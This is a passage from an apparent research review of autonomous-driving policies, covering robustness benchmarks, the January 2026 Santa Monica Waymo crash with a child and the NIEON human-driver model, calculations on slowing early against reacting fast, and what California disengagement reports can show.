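Removing the pedestrian barely changed how often the plans led to a collision. Yang and colleagues attribute the differences between policies mainly to how far each plans to drive. This explains the low rate for DiffusionDrive, which planned to drive half as far as the human, and the high rate for SimLingo. It does not explain why AutoVLA's plans led to almost three times as many collisions as Alpamayo 1.5's, even though Alpamayo 1.5 planned to go slightly further. Still, a policy can look careful around pedestrians just by planning to drive slowly everywhere.

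Darkening the frame changed every policy's plan more than removing the pedestrian did. A careful driver slows down at night, but three of the six policies planned to go faster in the darkened frames, by 12% to 37%, and so passed closer to the pedestrian. DiffusionDriveV2, the only one of the six with lidar, slowed by 8%.

The researchers used frames from Boston to make seven predictions before analysing the nuScenes frames from Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Four were correct, including the prediction that lighting would matter more than the pedestrian for every policy. The exact values often differed between the two cities, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single score.

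The results do not mean that these policies would hit 98% of pedestrians. The tests were open-loop, so no policy could replan as the car got closer. Most of the 787 cases also used an invented speed that may have conflicted with the recorded images. At the real speeds, only 53 cases needed a response, and a policy genuinely avoided the pedestrian in only one of them. Editing may leave traces in the images, and the researchers changed only the front camera's view. SimLingo had trained in simulation, so even unedited real images were unfamiliar to it. All six policies are research models, and a robotaxi has more sensors and safety checks.

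The human score also needs careful interpretation. The researchers could not record what the driver would have done without the pedestrian, so they compared the driver's real path with each policy's plan for the edited frame. The driver and the pedestrian could also adjust to each other on the real street, which favours the human path. The driver was not a novice, so the gap between 0.57 and 0.10 does not show how a new driver would compare.

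### Rare scenes from real roads

WOD-E2E, a dataset that Xu and colleagues at Waymo described in an October 2025 paper, contains real scenes rare enough to be unfamiliar to many policies. They searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs with automatic rules and a language model, then had people check the results. About 0.03% of the driving qualified. The dataset's 4,021 segments cover events such as animals on the road, cyclists losing control and flooded roads.

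Several responses to a rare event may be reasonable, so trained raters scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A policy's plan gets the score of the best-rated path it stays close to, and loses points as it moves away. Plans with a small distance error did not always score well. The entry WayNet, for example, had one of the lowest distance errors but a lower score than most of the others.

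Poutine, the best of the entries that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, averaged 7.99. A plan far from all three paths still receives a 4, even if it turns the wrong way at a junction, so a high average can include some very bad plans. The test is also open-loop, so it doesn't show what would happen if a car followed those plans.

KITScenes LongTail, first released in March 2026, adds 1,000 scenes recorded over two years, including road closures, accidents and bad weather. Wagner and colleagues used it to compare the actions a model writes out with the path it then plans. Models that write out their reasoning might handle unfamiliar hazards better by drawing on general knowledge. The best model, Nvidia's Alpamayo 2, averaged 5.06 on a scale where a crash scores 0 and expert-like driving scores 8 to 10. Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better than older driving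 models, which held for three of the four driving-specific reasoning models. The fourth, AutoVLA, scored below two of the three older models.

Across ten reasoning models, the planned path matched every stated action in only 3% to 50% of scenes, depending on the model. In one scene, the stated actions were to slow down and steer left because the right side of the lane was closed, but the planned path went straight at the same speed. For eight of the ten models, the stated action was usually better when the two disagreed. Turning the stated actions directly into a path improved those models' average scores.

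The exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, which were also the best planners. Their plans were better than their stated actions, and hiding the reasoning from the part of the model that generates the path made almost no difference. A sensible explanation from either model is therefore poor evidence that it will drive sensibly.

Closed-loop tests also suggest that generating language can either help or harm a policy's driving. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SimLingo repeatedly with and without generated language. Language improved the driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. SimLingo's success rate rose from 67.3% to 76.2% when the researchers added a small network that turned language on only when it seemed likely to help.

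### What improves the results

Newer policies do better on Fail2Drive, but they are not noticeably less sensitive to unfamiliar scenes. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports that TFv6 succeeded on 70.7% of the new routes and BridgeDrive on 75.0%, compared with 61.1% for the best learned policy in the original test. They also did better on familiar routes, at 93.3% and 95.0%, so their relative drops were 24% and 21%, about the same as the average for the older policies.

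Training a policy on its own mistakes seems to narrow the gap. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) let SimLingo drive in simulation and had an expert program take over when a collision was likely or had just happened. They then used a version of the DAgger method from the previous section to train SimLingo on the expert's corrections. Its success rate on Fail2Drive's new routes rose from 55% to 63%, but only from 79.3% to 80.3% on the familiar ones. It also began stopping at fully blocked roads, although the extra training had not included that scenario. The researchers also replaced SimLingo's language model, but the new one had driven about as well as the old one in early tests, so the training probably explains most of the gain.

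Reinforcement learning in simulated rare events also looks promising. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) describes TakeVLA, a policy that practises by trial and error in reconstructions of scenes where an expert had to take over. It succeeded on 73.7% of routes in Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark, compared with 67.4% for a similar policy that Zhong and colleagues built without reinforcement learning. But the two policies also differed in other ways, and Bench2Drive mostly tests familiar scenarios.

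On WOD-E2E, reinforcement learning helped Poutine more than it helped AutoVLA. Poutine's training rewarded the raters' score, whereas AutoVLA's rewarded a small distance error. Poutine was later evaluated on the raters' score too, which may explain some of its larger gain. *OPTED* (2026) notes that nobody has yet demonstrated practical reinforcement learning for end-to-end policies at the scale superhuman driving would require.

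The public evidence for larger datasets is weaker. Xu and colleagues report that extra data clearly helped policies built on language models but helped other types only slightly. Yet HMVLM, a language-based policy trained on WOD-E2E alone, scored 7.74, while AutoVLA, trained on three datasets, scored 7.56. These policies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of data, and none was trained on anything comparable to a robotaxi company's records.

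The largest gains came from adding checks to a policy without retraining it. The AutoAgent0 system uses extra detectors to find objects and applies rules to reject unsafe plans. If it rejects every plan, a language model chooses another manoeuvre, such as reversing or going round the obstacle. With this system, BridgeDrive's success rate on the new routes rose from 75.0% to 85.3%. A weaker policy, SparseDriveV2, improved from 52.7% to 81.0%.

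Across familiar and new routes combined, rules that reject bad plans, used alone, cut SparseDriveV2's collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route. However, its success rate fell from 63.4% to 60.0% because the car often stopped with no alternative plan. Adding better detection and alternative manoeuvres raised the success rate to 83.4%, though collisions rose slightly to 0.145 per route.

In a smaller comparison, a monitor slowed the car whenever the policy was unsure which plan to choose. The success rate fell from 63.8% to 46.3%, which supports the earlier concern that a car relying on its own uncertainty will stop too often. AutoAgent0's language model needs seconds to choose a manoeuvre, which is fast enough for a blocked road but too slow for a child stepping out from behind a van.

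### Which failures resemble a novice's

No novices have driven these routes, so comparing them with the learned policies is a matter of judgement. The closest match is probably the policies' failure to wait for a gap in traffic. In the left-turn experiment described earlier, teenagers also made errors choosing gaps, even after hazard training and with the other vehicles in plain view.

Kuipers and colleagues describe a similar mismatch between stated and planned actions in some new drivers, who can identify a danger but don't leave a safety margin. The causes probably differ, since a teenager may be in a hurry or showing off, whereas some driving models generate a path that depends only weakly on the text they have just produced.

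Novice drivers have more trouble with search and attention than with recognizing obstacles. They may look down at the radio for three seconds or fail to check the corner of a parked truck, but they don't typically drive into a brick wall in clear view or fail to avoid a construction site because someone has removed the warning sign. A seventeen-year-old who has never seen a hay bale on the road still knows that a car can't drive through one. Most of these tests put the hazard in full view of sensors that record continuously, so they reveal little about whether a policy shares novices' weakness in search and attention.

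The learned policies' failures were also harder to predict than a novice driver's. An instructor who has seen a teenager stop for a lorry blocking the road can reasonably expect the same teenager to stop for a wall. In these tests, a policy's success with one obstacle was a poor guide to how it would handle the next.

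## Hidden pedestrians: slowing early against reacting fast

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out between stopped cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. In the previous section's tests, the hazard was mostly in plain view, but this car could not see the girl until she emerged. Waymo points to how hard the car braked once she appeared. Its critics ask why the car was not already going more slowly, since children are obviously to be expected near a school at drop-off time.

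### What happened in Santa Monica

The most detailed account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents. It draws on video from a school security camera and the car. At about 8:30 a.m., the Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and drove north with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth, moved towards its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. The road was dry and the weather clear.

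NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), issued five days after the crash, says the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB describes a queue. The NTSB had the video, so its description is probably more accurate. NHTSA adds that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Police said the girl had crossed away from the guard and outside an available crosswalk, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press's *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

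The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The NTSB does not give the car's speed inside that zone. Ordinary acceleration could take a car from 15 to 17 mph within a few metres, so the published figures are not enough to tell whether the Waymo broke the 15 mph limit. It is also unclear from them why the car was going 8 mph below the 25 mph limit. It may have been driving cautiously or still picking up speed after the turn.

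Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo presents the difference as evidence that its system improves safety. Both impact speeds come only from Waymo, and the NTSB's preliminary report gives none. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, called on the company to release its video, which would also show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

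NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January to determine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. It also planned to examine how Waymo's vehicles are meant to behave in and around school zones, whether they keep to the speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. A remote assistance agent in Michigan had called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

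NHTSA does not appear to have published a result. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency opened a separate query into school-bus violations by Waymo vehicles. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed the Santa Monica crash as an ongoing case in June 2026, and NTSB's page on the crash still gave no probable cause in September.

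### How Waymo models an attentive driver

Waymo's statement does not name the model behind the 14 mph figure. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* links the figure to NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a benchmark that Waymo introduced in 2022. NIEON simulates a driver who is sober, rested and always looking at the danger. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain how it works in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*.

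The model first predicts when the driver will respond. Analysts mark the moment when something surprising starts to happen and the moment when the evidence for it is complete. The time between the two is called the ramp-up time, and the prediction is a straight line:

response time = c + m × ramp-up time

Waymo estimated c and m from recordings of real crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was watching the road. The ramp-up time is short when a child darts out, so the driver responds quickly, and it is longer when a car ahead slows gradually.

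The simulated driver then brakes, with deceleration rising to a maximum of 8.3 m/s² over about a quarter of a second. The simulation also tries braking while swerving left and while swerving right, if there is room, and keeps the best outcome. A real driver has to choose one option without knowing how the others would have turned out.

This standard is demanding in some ways, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no human is so consistently attentive. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) reports that Waymo uses a smaller c for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the simulated human respond sooner and raises the standard for the car. In simulations of 16 conflicts based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, the simulated human avoided 10 collisions and Waymo's system avoided 12. All the researchers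 on both papers worked for Waymo.

### What the model leaves out

Scanlon and colleagues separate two ways of preventing a crash. Conflict avoidance is driving in a way that keeps dangerous situations from arising, such as keeping to the speed limit and allowing for blocked views. Collision avoidance is the emergency braking or steering a driver does when a dangerous situation arises anyway. NIEON covers only collision avoidance. Until the conflict begins, the modelled human has the same speed and position as the Waymo did.

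The 14 mph figure therefore describes an attentive human who was already doing 17 mph when the girl appeared. It doesn't cover a driver who had seen the queue of cars outside a school and slowed to 12 mph, or one who was doing 25 mph, as the law allowed at that point. The model thus assumes that the human approached as cautiously as the Waymo, but no more so. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor interviewed by KQED, said that Waymos obey the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more.

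In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Philip Koopman argues that robotaxis should be compared with a careful, competent driver who adjusts to a scene's risks before any particular danger is visible. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, considers a child stepping out among stopped cars entirely predictable at drop-off time. He makes the same argument about a robotaxi from another company, Zoox, that hit an opening car door six days before the Santa Monica crash. Zoox called the contact unavoidable, but a careful driver who noticed someone sitting in a newly parked car might have slowed or moved over before the door opened.

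Koopman also told Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Quick reflexes do little to help a novice who passes a parked truck at full speed without checking its corner.

Waymo had anticipated this kind of conflict. While preparing to launch in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it found more street parking and double parking than in Chandler, and eight to nine times as many pedestrians. Kusano and colleagues describe how the company added test scenarios in which people emerge from behind double-parked vehicles. To pass, the system had to match or beat NIEON on collisions and serious injuries across each group of scenarios. But these tests measure the emergency response, so a system could pass them without slowing down for a blocked view. Waymo also uses other pre-launch tests, which may cover earlier caution.

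In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD simulates a driver whose beliefs about other road users change as a scene develops, and Waymo states that it can represent a competent driver who avoids getting into a conflict at all. The underlying paper, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026), reports a close match with human behaviour in two driving-simulator studies. ReD could fill the gap that Koopman identifies, but Waymo does not revisit Santa Monica in its announcement. A useful test would be to let ReD choose its own speed as it approaches the queue.

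### How much slowing early is worth

The example below uses simple arithmetic to illustrate how a slower approach compares with a faster reaction. It takes only the speeds from Waymo's account of the crash and assumes the delays and the braking rate, so it is not a reconstruction.

A car travelling at speed v covers vτ metres during a delay of τ seconds before braking starts. If it then brakes at a constant rate a, it needs another v²/(2a) metres to stop:

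stopping distance = vτ + v²/(2a)

If the pedestrian is d metres away and the car cannot stop in time, it hits her at

impact speed = √(v² − 2a(d − vτ)),

provided that braking has begun by then. Let a be 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, and let the robotaxi's delay be 0.2 seconds. At 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second, it travels 1.5 metres before it starts to brake. Slowing to 6 mph takes another 3.6 metres. The girl would therefore have been about 5.1 metres away when she appeared.

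Over the same distance, a human driver with a 0.5-second delay at 17 mph would travel 3.8 metres before starting to brake. With only 1.3 metres left, the car would hit her at about 14 mph, the same as Waymo's figure. If the driver had already slowed to 12 mph, the car would stop in 4.7 metres with the same delay and not hit her.

| Speed when the pedestrian appears 5.1 m away | 0.2 s delay | 0.5 s delay |
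|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits at 21 mph | Hits at 25 mph, before braking |
| 17 mph | Hits at 6 mph | Hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in 4.6 m | Hits at 10 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in 3.1 m | Stops in 4.7 m |

*Illustration with braking at 7 m/s².*

At 17 mph, the slower reaction adds 2.3 metres to the stopping distance, but dropping to 12 mph cuts it by 3.2 metres. Slowing early can therefore help more than reacting faster. The effect is large because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The robotaxi would have benefited too, since with its 0.2-second delay it would have stopped in time from 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left.

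The example assumes an attentive driver. A distracted driver might take a full second to react, and a car doing 12 mph would travel 5.4 metres in that time and hit her at 12 mph. The robotaxi hit her at half that speed, 6 mph. Waymo's claim is therefore plausible as a comparison with many real drivers, even if a careful one would have avoided the crash.

The calculation also assumes that the girl was standing still in the car's path, so it probably understates the value of slowing. She was crossing from the car's left, and the car hit her near its right headlight, so she was almost out of its path. If the car had arrived a fraction of a second later, it might have missed her without stopping.

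### Planning for someone who may not be there

A driving system can slow for a blocked view without recognising anything unusual about the scene. Its planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, can place an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of whatever blocks the view and choose a speed that would be safe if that person stepped out. RAPT teaches teenagers to look at the same edge. Scanlon and colleagues describe a related approach, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which uses mathematical limits to keep a vehicle out of situations where it could not avoid a collision.

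Suppose a pedestrian emerges w metres to the side of the car's path and moves towards it at speed u. They will reach the path in w/u seconds. If the car is closer than v × w/u metres, its front will already have passed. If it is further away, it needs to be able to stop within that distance:

vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ v × w/u

Dividing by v and rearranging gives the highest speed that meets this condition:

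v ≤ 2a(w/u − τ)

This simplified rule ignores pedestrians who run into the side of the car, but it shows how much the highest safe speed depends on what the planner assumes about the pedestrian. With a gap of 1.5 metres, braking at 7 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, that speed is 25 mph for someone walking at 1.5 metres per second and about 9 mph for a child running at 3 metres per second.

Fast reactions also help, because they let a car pass the same obstruction safely at a higher speed. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the highest safe speed falls to about 16 mph for the walker and to zero for the running child. The child would cross the gap in half a second, before the driver had started to brake.

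A planner that always assumed a child was about to run out would be impractically slow. A kilometre of street lined with parked cars takes about a minute and a half at 25 mph and about four minutes at 9 mph. Slow driving also holds up other traffic, and drivers behind may overtake where they shouldn't. If a robotaxi brakes hard, the car behind may run into it. Kusano and colleagues note that their tests do not estimate the risk of such secondary collisions. Easing off early gives following drivers more warning, unless the car does it so often that they stop taking notice.

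A more practical planner would weigh the danger against the delay. In its simplest form, it would choose the speed v that minimises

p × H(v) + k × L/v,

where p is the chance that someone steps out, H(v) is the expected harm if they do, L is the length of the street in question and k is the cost assigned to each second of travel. When p is high, the best speed is low. At midnight, p would be tiny beside the queue in Santa Monica, and the car could reasonably pass at close to the limit. At 8:30 on a school morning it would be much higher. Passing a 40-metre queue at 12 mph instead of 17 costs only about two seconds, which seems a small price at that time of day.

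Much of what a system needs to estimate p is easy to obtain. Maps can hold the locations of schools, and a clock gives the time. The Waymo had also just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. Other clues are harder to write down in advance, such as a car door opening on the far side of a queue. Liu, Yan and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, note that early systems relied on predefined knowledge, such as that a child might emerge from behind a stopped bus. Someone had to encode each new situation by hand, which is one reason to try models that have learned about the world from large collections of images and text.

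### Can models infer a hidden hazard?

The early evidence from small models is discouraging. In *BD-HazardVLM* (October 2026), Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues tested three vision-language models, which take in images and answer in words, on 500 road scenes from Bangladesh. The scenes included rickshaws, roadside markets and buses that blocked the view. For each image, the model had to state whether there was a major hazard, its type and severity, whether it was immediate or latent, and what the driver should do.

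The models were right about whether a hazard was present in 88.0% to 89.2% of the scenes. But 445 of the 500 scenes contained one, so always predicting a hazard would score 89.0%. A warning that is nearly always on doesn't help a planner decide where to slow.

The models did far worse on timing, scoring 1.6% to 12.4%. Here too, a fixed answer would have scored far higher. Always answering "latent" would have scored 80.8%, because 404 of the hazards were latent. The weakest model, MiniCPM-V-4.6, called every hazard either immediate or both immediate and latent.

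Mistaking a latent danger for an immediate one is a cautious error, and the models often recommended sensible general precautions such as slowing down. They had more trouble choosing actions that fitted the scene, such as watching areas hidden from view or not overtaking. Their judgements of severity were less cautious. InternVL3-8B scored highest overall on severity, at 61.2%, but recognised none of the 58 most serious cases.

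These results apply to three small, openly available models that had no special training for the task. Al Maruf and colleagues warn against extending them to larger or proprietary models, and a robotaxi company's model may do much better. Each model received only one still image per scene, so it could not use movement as a clue. The labels are also uncertain, because one student first labelled each image and reviewers checked those labels rather than labelling the images independently.

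Liu and colleagues used video to test whether training helps models infer hidden hazards. They collected 523 driving scenes in which a visible clue came before a hidden hazard, such as a car ahead braking for an obstacle that the camera could not yet see. In 153 scenes, the largest group, something blocked the view of another road user. The input was five frames covering two seconds, all from before the hazard became visible, so the models could not score well merely by spotting it. They then trained seven small models, with one to eight billion parameters, to describe the scene, identify the clue, infer the hazard and recommend an action. They call the trained versions PR-Reasoner.

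A separate AI model compared the answers with reference answers and scored them from 0 to 1. The table gives the scores for the largest Qwen model and the range across all seven.

| What the score measures (higher is better) | Qwen3-VL-8B, before → after training | All seven models, before | All seven models, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the hidden hazard | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.22–0.36 | 0.27–0.45 |
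| Avoiding unsupported claims of risk | 0.04 → 0.26 | 0.02–0.13 | 0.03–0.26 |
| Recommending a suitable action | 0.60 → 0.81 | 0.27–0.60 | 0.77–0.83 |

The models' recommended actions improved much more than their understanding of the hazard. Every scene in the collection contained a hazard, so a model could have learned that "slow down and keep lane" is usually a good answer without working out what was hidden. The scoring penalised unnecessary braking, but a fair test of over-caution would also need many ordinary scenes in which nothing happens. The models scored very low on avoiding unsupported claims, which suggests that false alarms would be common in such scenes.

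The Qwen model's results for blocked views were mixed. Across all 523 scenes, including those used in training, its score for identifying the hazard rose from 0.27 to 0.45 in the main group of blocked views but fell from 0.41 to 0.29 at crosswalks and junctions with a blocked view. Liu and colleagues found that the model often misjudged how the car was approaching the crossing, particularly at higher speeds.

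In a separate open-loop test, the researchers fed the trained Qwen model's internal representation of each scene into a simple planner. The overall planning score rose from 67.1 to 71.1 out of 100. The scores for collisions and progress along the route both improved, so the planner did not improve just by driving more slowly. This is better evidence of useful learning than the written answers, although the test did not measure hidden hazards separately.

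The models' response time is another obstacle. In the median scene, the hazard became visible 1.63 seconds after the clue appeared. The two trained models that Liu and colleagues timed took 1.49 and 2.35 seconds to produce a full answer on data-centre hardware. At 17 mph, a car covers 11 metres in the shorter of those times and 18 metres in the longer. A model this slow could still help with lasting clues, such as a school entrance or a long queue of cars, by slowing the car well before it reaches them. If a door opens two seconds before a child runs out, the car would need a faster planner or would have to be moving slowly already.

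## What disengagement reports can and cannot show

From 2014 until April 2026, California required companies testing automated vehicles to report their disengagements, or switches out of automated mode, every year. These reports were the main public record of how often driving systems got into difficulty on real roads, which benchmarks and simulations do not show.

### Who had to report

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a rule in the California Code of Regulations, applied to every company with a permit to test automated vehicles on public roads, with or without a driver inside. Companies had to state the type of road, who or what had ended automated mode, and the cause in plain language. They also had to report each vehicle's monthly mileage in automated mode.

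According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles notice *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the reports did not cover simulation, private roads, other states, or systems that a human must supervise at all times. Vehicles operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers, were also exempt.

The state wrote the rule to monitor testing, and most of its definition of a disengagement depends on a test driver, whom a deployed robotaxi does not have. A company also had to certify that its vehicles could obey traffic law before deploying them. The state could still have included deployed vehicles, because the rule covered driverless test vehicles, which had no test driver either. The California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, a bill in the 2023–2024 session, would have extended the rule to deployed vehicles,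 but their exemption was still in force in February 2026.

The exemption left most of the largest fleet's driving out of the reports. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025. Its last disengagement report covered 3.3 million miles.

### The last annual figures

Companies logged more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, about 4.2 million of them with no driver. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives a total of about 4.5 million for the year before, including 553,000 driverless miles.

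The company figures below come from a press release, *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, by Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that was criticising a ballot measure filed by Uber.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

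*December 2024 to November 2025.*

The three companies' miles add up to 4.7 million, which is close to the state's total for testing with a safety driver, so the table probably leaves out driverless testing.

The reports do not establish that Zoox's system is three times as good as Waymo's. The state warns that it did not design them for comparing companies, and The Robot Report, a trade news site, points out that each company decides for itself what counts as a disengagement. Zoox's rate also rests on only 20 events. Even if these were independent, chance alone means the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 39,000 and 99,000 miles per disengagement.

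Differences between companies were even larger in the first year of reporting. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found that Google had about 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Mercedes-Benz about 980.

### Why Nuro's rate may have fallen

Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in the previous year to 646 in the last one, as its disengagements rose from 103 to 244 and its mileage fell by a quarter. The drop is too large to attribute to chance, but it does not show that the software got worse.

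Harder routes alone could raise a company's disengagement rate. Suppose its test cars disengage once every 4,000 miles in quiet suburbs and once every 200 miles in a busy city centre. In the first year they drive 200,000 suburban miles and 10,000 city miles, with 50 disengagements in each place, or one every 2,100 miles overall. In the second year they drive 120,000 suburban miles and 40,000 city miles, with 30 disengagements in the suburbs and 200 in the city, or about one every 696 miles overall, even though the cars drive as well as before.

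Nuro was preparing a robotaxi service with Uber that the companies hoped to launch in San Francisco, so it may well have moved its testing to busier streets. The reports could not show whether it did, because companies gave the type of road for each disengagement but not the miles they drove on each type, which are needed to calculate separate rates. Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021), in *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*, recommended adding details of the test area, because unfamiliar roads can raise the disengagement rate.

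A new software version may also disengage more often while engineers are still finding its faults, or because they have set it to hand over control sooner. Google said in its first report that it deliberately set cautious thresholds, according to Automotive Fleet's *Google's Self-Driving Software Still Learning* (2016). "Our objective is not to minimize disengages," the company wrote. It wanted to collect as much data as it could while driving safely.

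The number of reported disengagements also depends on when test drivers take over and which takeovers the company counts. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, told its drivers to take over as often as they felt necessary, including for passenger comfort. But the state required companies to report only takeovers needed for safety, so the company had to decide which ones qualified. Google did this partly by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. It concluded that 13 of the 69 driver takeovers in its first report would probably have ended in a crash otherwise.

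Dixit and colleagues found that in months when the technology failed more often per mile, drivers also took over more often (a correlation of 0.73). They attribute this to lost trust, but harder routes could also have caused both increases. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the disengagement rate may fall over time just because drivers come to trust a system that has not changed. Nuro's rate could have risen without any change in its system if the company hired new test drivers or told its existing ones to be more careful.

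### Test drivers and driving instructors

A test driver taking the wheel looks much like an instructor pressing the second brake pedal. The closest human data come from *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025), which studied 25 licensed drivers learning to drive cars remotely for the company Vay in Las Vegas. The learners watched the road on screens while a safety driver sat in the car. They drove 14,292 kilometres, and the safety driver took over 183 times because of their mistakes, such as drifting out of the lane or braking too late for a sign.

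Takeovers became much less frequent over the first 400 kilometres and then levelled off. The learners' average speed rose over the same period, so they did not improve just by slowing down. But only 16 of the 25 learners contributed data beyond 500 kilometres. If weaker drivers were less likely to get that far, some of the improvement came from a change in who was driving.

These learners needed a takeover about every 49 miles and Nuro's cars had a disengagement about every 646, but this 13-fold difference does not measure relative safety. Hans and Adamy excluded technical failures and other people's bad driving, whereas California's count included both. The remote drivers also dealt with video delay and could not feel the car move. They drove only by day, in dry weather and on streets with limits of up to 35 mph.

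Ordinary driving lessons would be even harder to compare. An instructor may choose busier roads as a learner improves, so the number of interventions can stay the same while the learner's skill grows. Instructors also step in to teach, and may tell a teenager to slow down beside a parked van even though nobody is there. A test driver has little reason to take over from a car that passes the van slightly too fast, and if no child steps out, the car's failure to anticipate one will probably not appear in the reports.

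Supervised performance is also an incomplete guide to performance once supervision ends. Novices have their highest crash rates just after they start driving without a supervising adult, and California's disengagement reports stopped covering a vehicle when a company moved it from testing to deployment.

### How researchers sorted the causes

The state did not give companies a list of causes to choose from, so research teams created their own categories. Dixit and colleagues found that system failures, including hardware and software faults, were the most common cause in the first year of reports. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak later examined a much larger set, with 159,840 disengagements from reports up to November 2018, according to *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), they attributed 35% to planning, 26%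 to hardware or software, 21% to perception, 7% to vehicle control, and the remaining 11% to other causes, including weather and other road users.

Such totals depend heavily on which companies reported the most events. Apple and Uber filed so many disengagements for 2018 that Sinha and colleagues had to split each company's records into several files. Humans initiated only 25% of disengagements in the Boggs sample, but in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021), which used reports up to 2020, test drivers initiated more than 80%. Drivers probably did not change enough in two years to explain the difference.

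The categories also overlap. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* links 61 of Waymo's 110 disengagements in 2019 to perception, but counts wrong predictions of what other road users would do as perception problems. Another researcher could reasonably put those under planning. Bad sensor data may also cause a bad plan, and the public reports rarely contain enough detail to show whether it did.

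Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used software to group the 2023 reports by their wording. The reports listed 6,584 disengagements but contained only 312 different descriptions, because companies reused stock sentences. Ward attributed 1,926 disengagements, or 29%, to wrong predictions that led to a poor plan. Each description appeared 21 times on average, so that share may largely reflect how often a few companies used particular phrases. Ward also cites researchers who tried to turn the reports into test scenarios and found many too repetitive and vague to reconstruct.

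### How many were distribution shift?

Disengagement reports cannot reliably show how many disengagements were cases of distribution shift, because they included little about what happened on the road and nothing about how common such situations were in the system's training data. An analyst would need both to classify a disengagement this way.

The Boggs sample suggests a rough upper limit on the share of disengagements that unfamiliar scenes could have caused. Hardware, software and control problems made up 33%, and most of these probably had little to do with the scene, which leaves about two-thirds at most. The true share is probably much lower, since a system can misjudge an ordinary car changing lanes, and people do unpredictable things in familiar places.

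Some descriptions look more like unfamiliar hazards, such as sun glare, small debris in the road, construction zones and, in one case, "too big rain". But even these might have been common in a company's training data. The Good–Turing method described earlier does not work on these reports, because it needs a count of the kinds of event that occurred only once, and companies use the same stock sentences for different kinds of event.

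Companies with full driving logs can learn more about a disengagement than the reports show. *DRARL* (2025) describes a method that predicts 1,000 possible next movements for each nearby road user and looks for actual movements with a probability below 0.01%. In one case, it traced a disengagement to the moment when a crossing pedestrian sped up. In another, it ruled out most of the surrounding vehicles and identified one that had unexpectedly begun to overtake. The prediction model had given both movements a very low probability, even though a pedestrian speeding up and a car overtaking are familiar kinds of hazard.

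### The Pony.ai crash

A driving system can fail without encountering an unfamiliar scene, as a crash in October 2021 shows. A test vehicle from the robotaxi developer Pony.ai hit a centre divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. According to the California State Assembly, federal investigators traced the shutdown to a rare combination of errors involving tiny differences in how the computer rounded numbers. A diagnostic check could flag one of these harmless differences as an error in the car's location.

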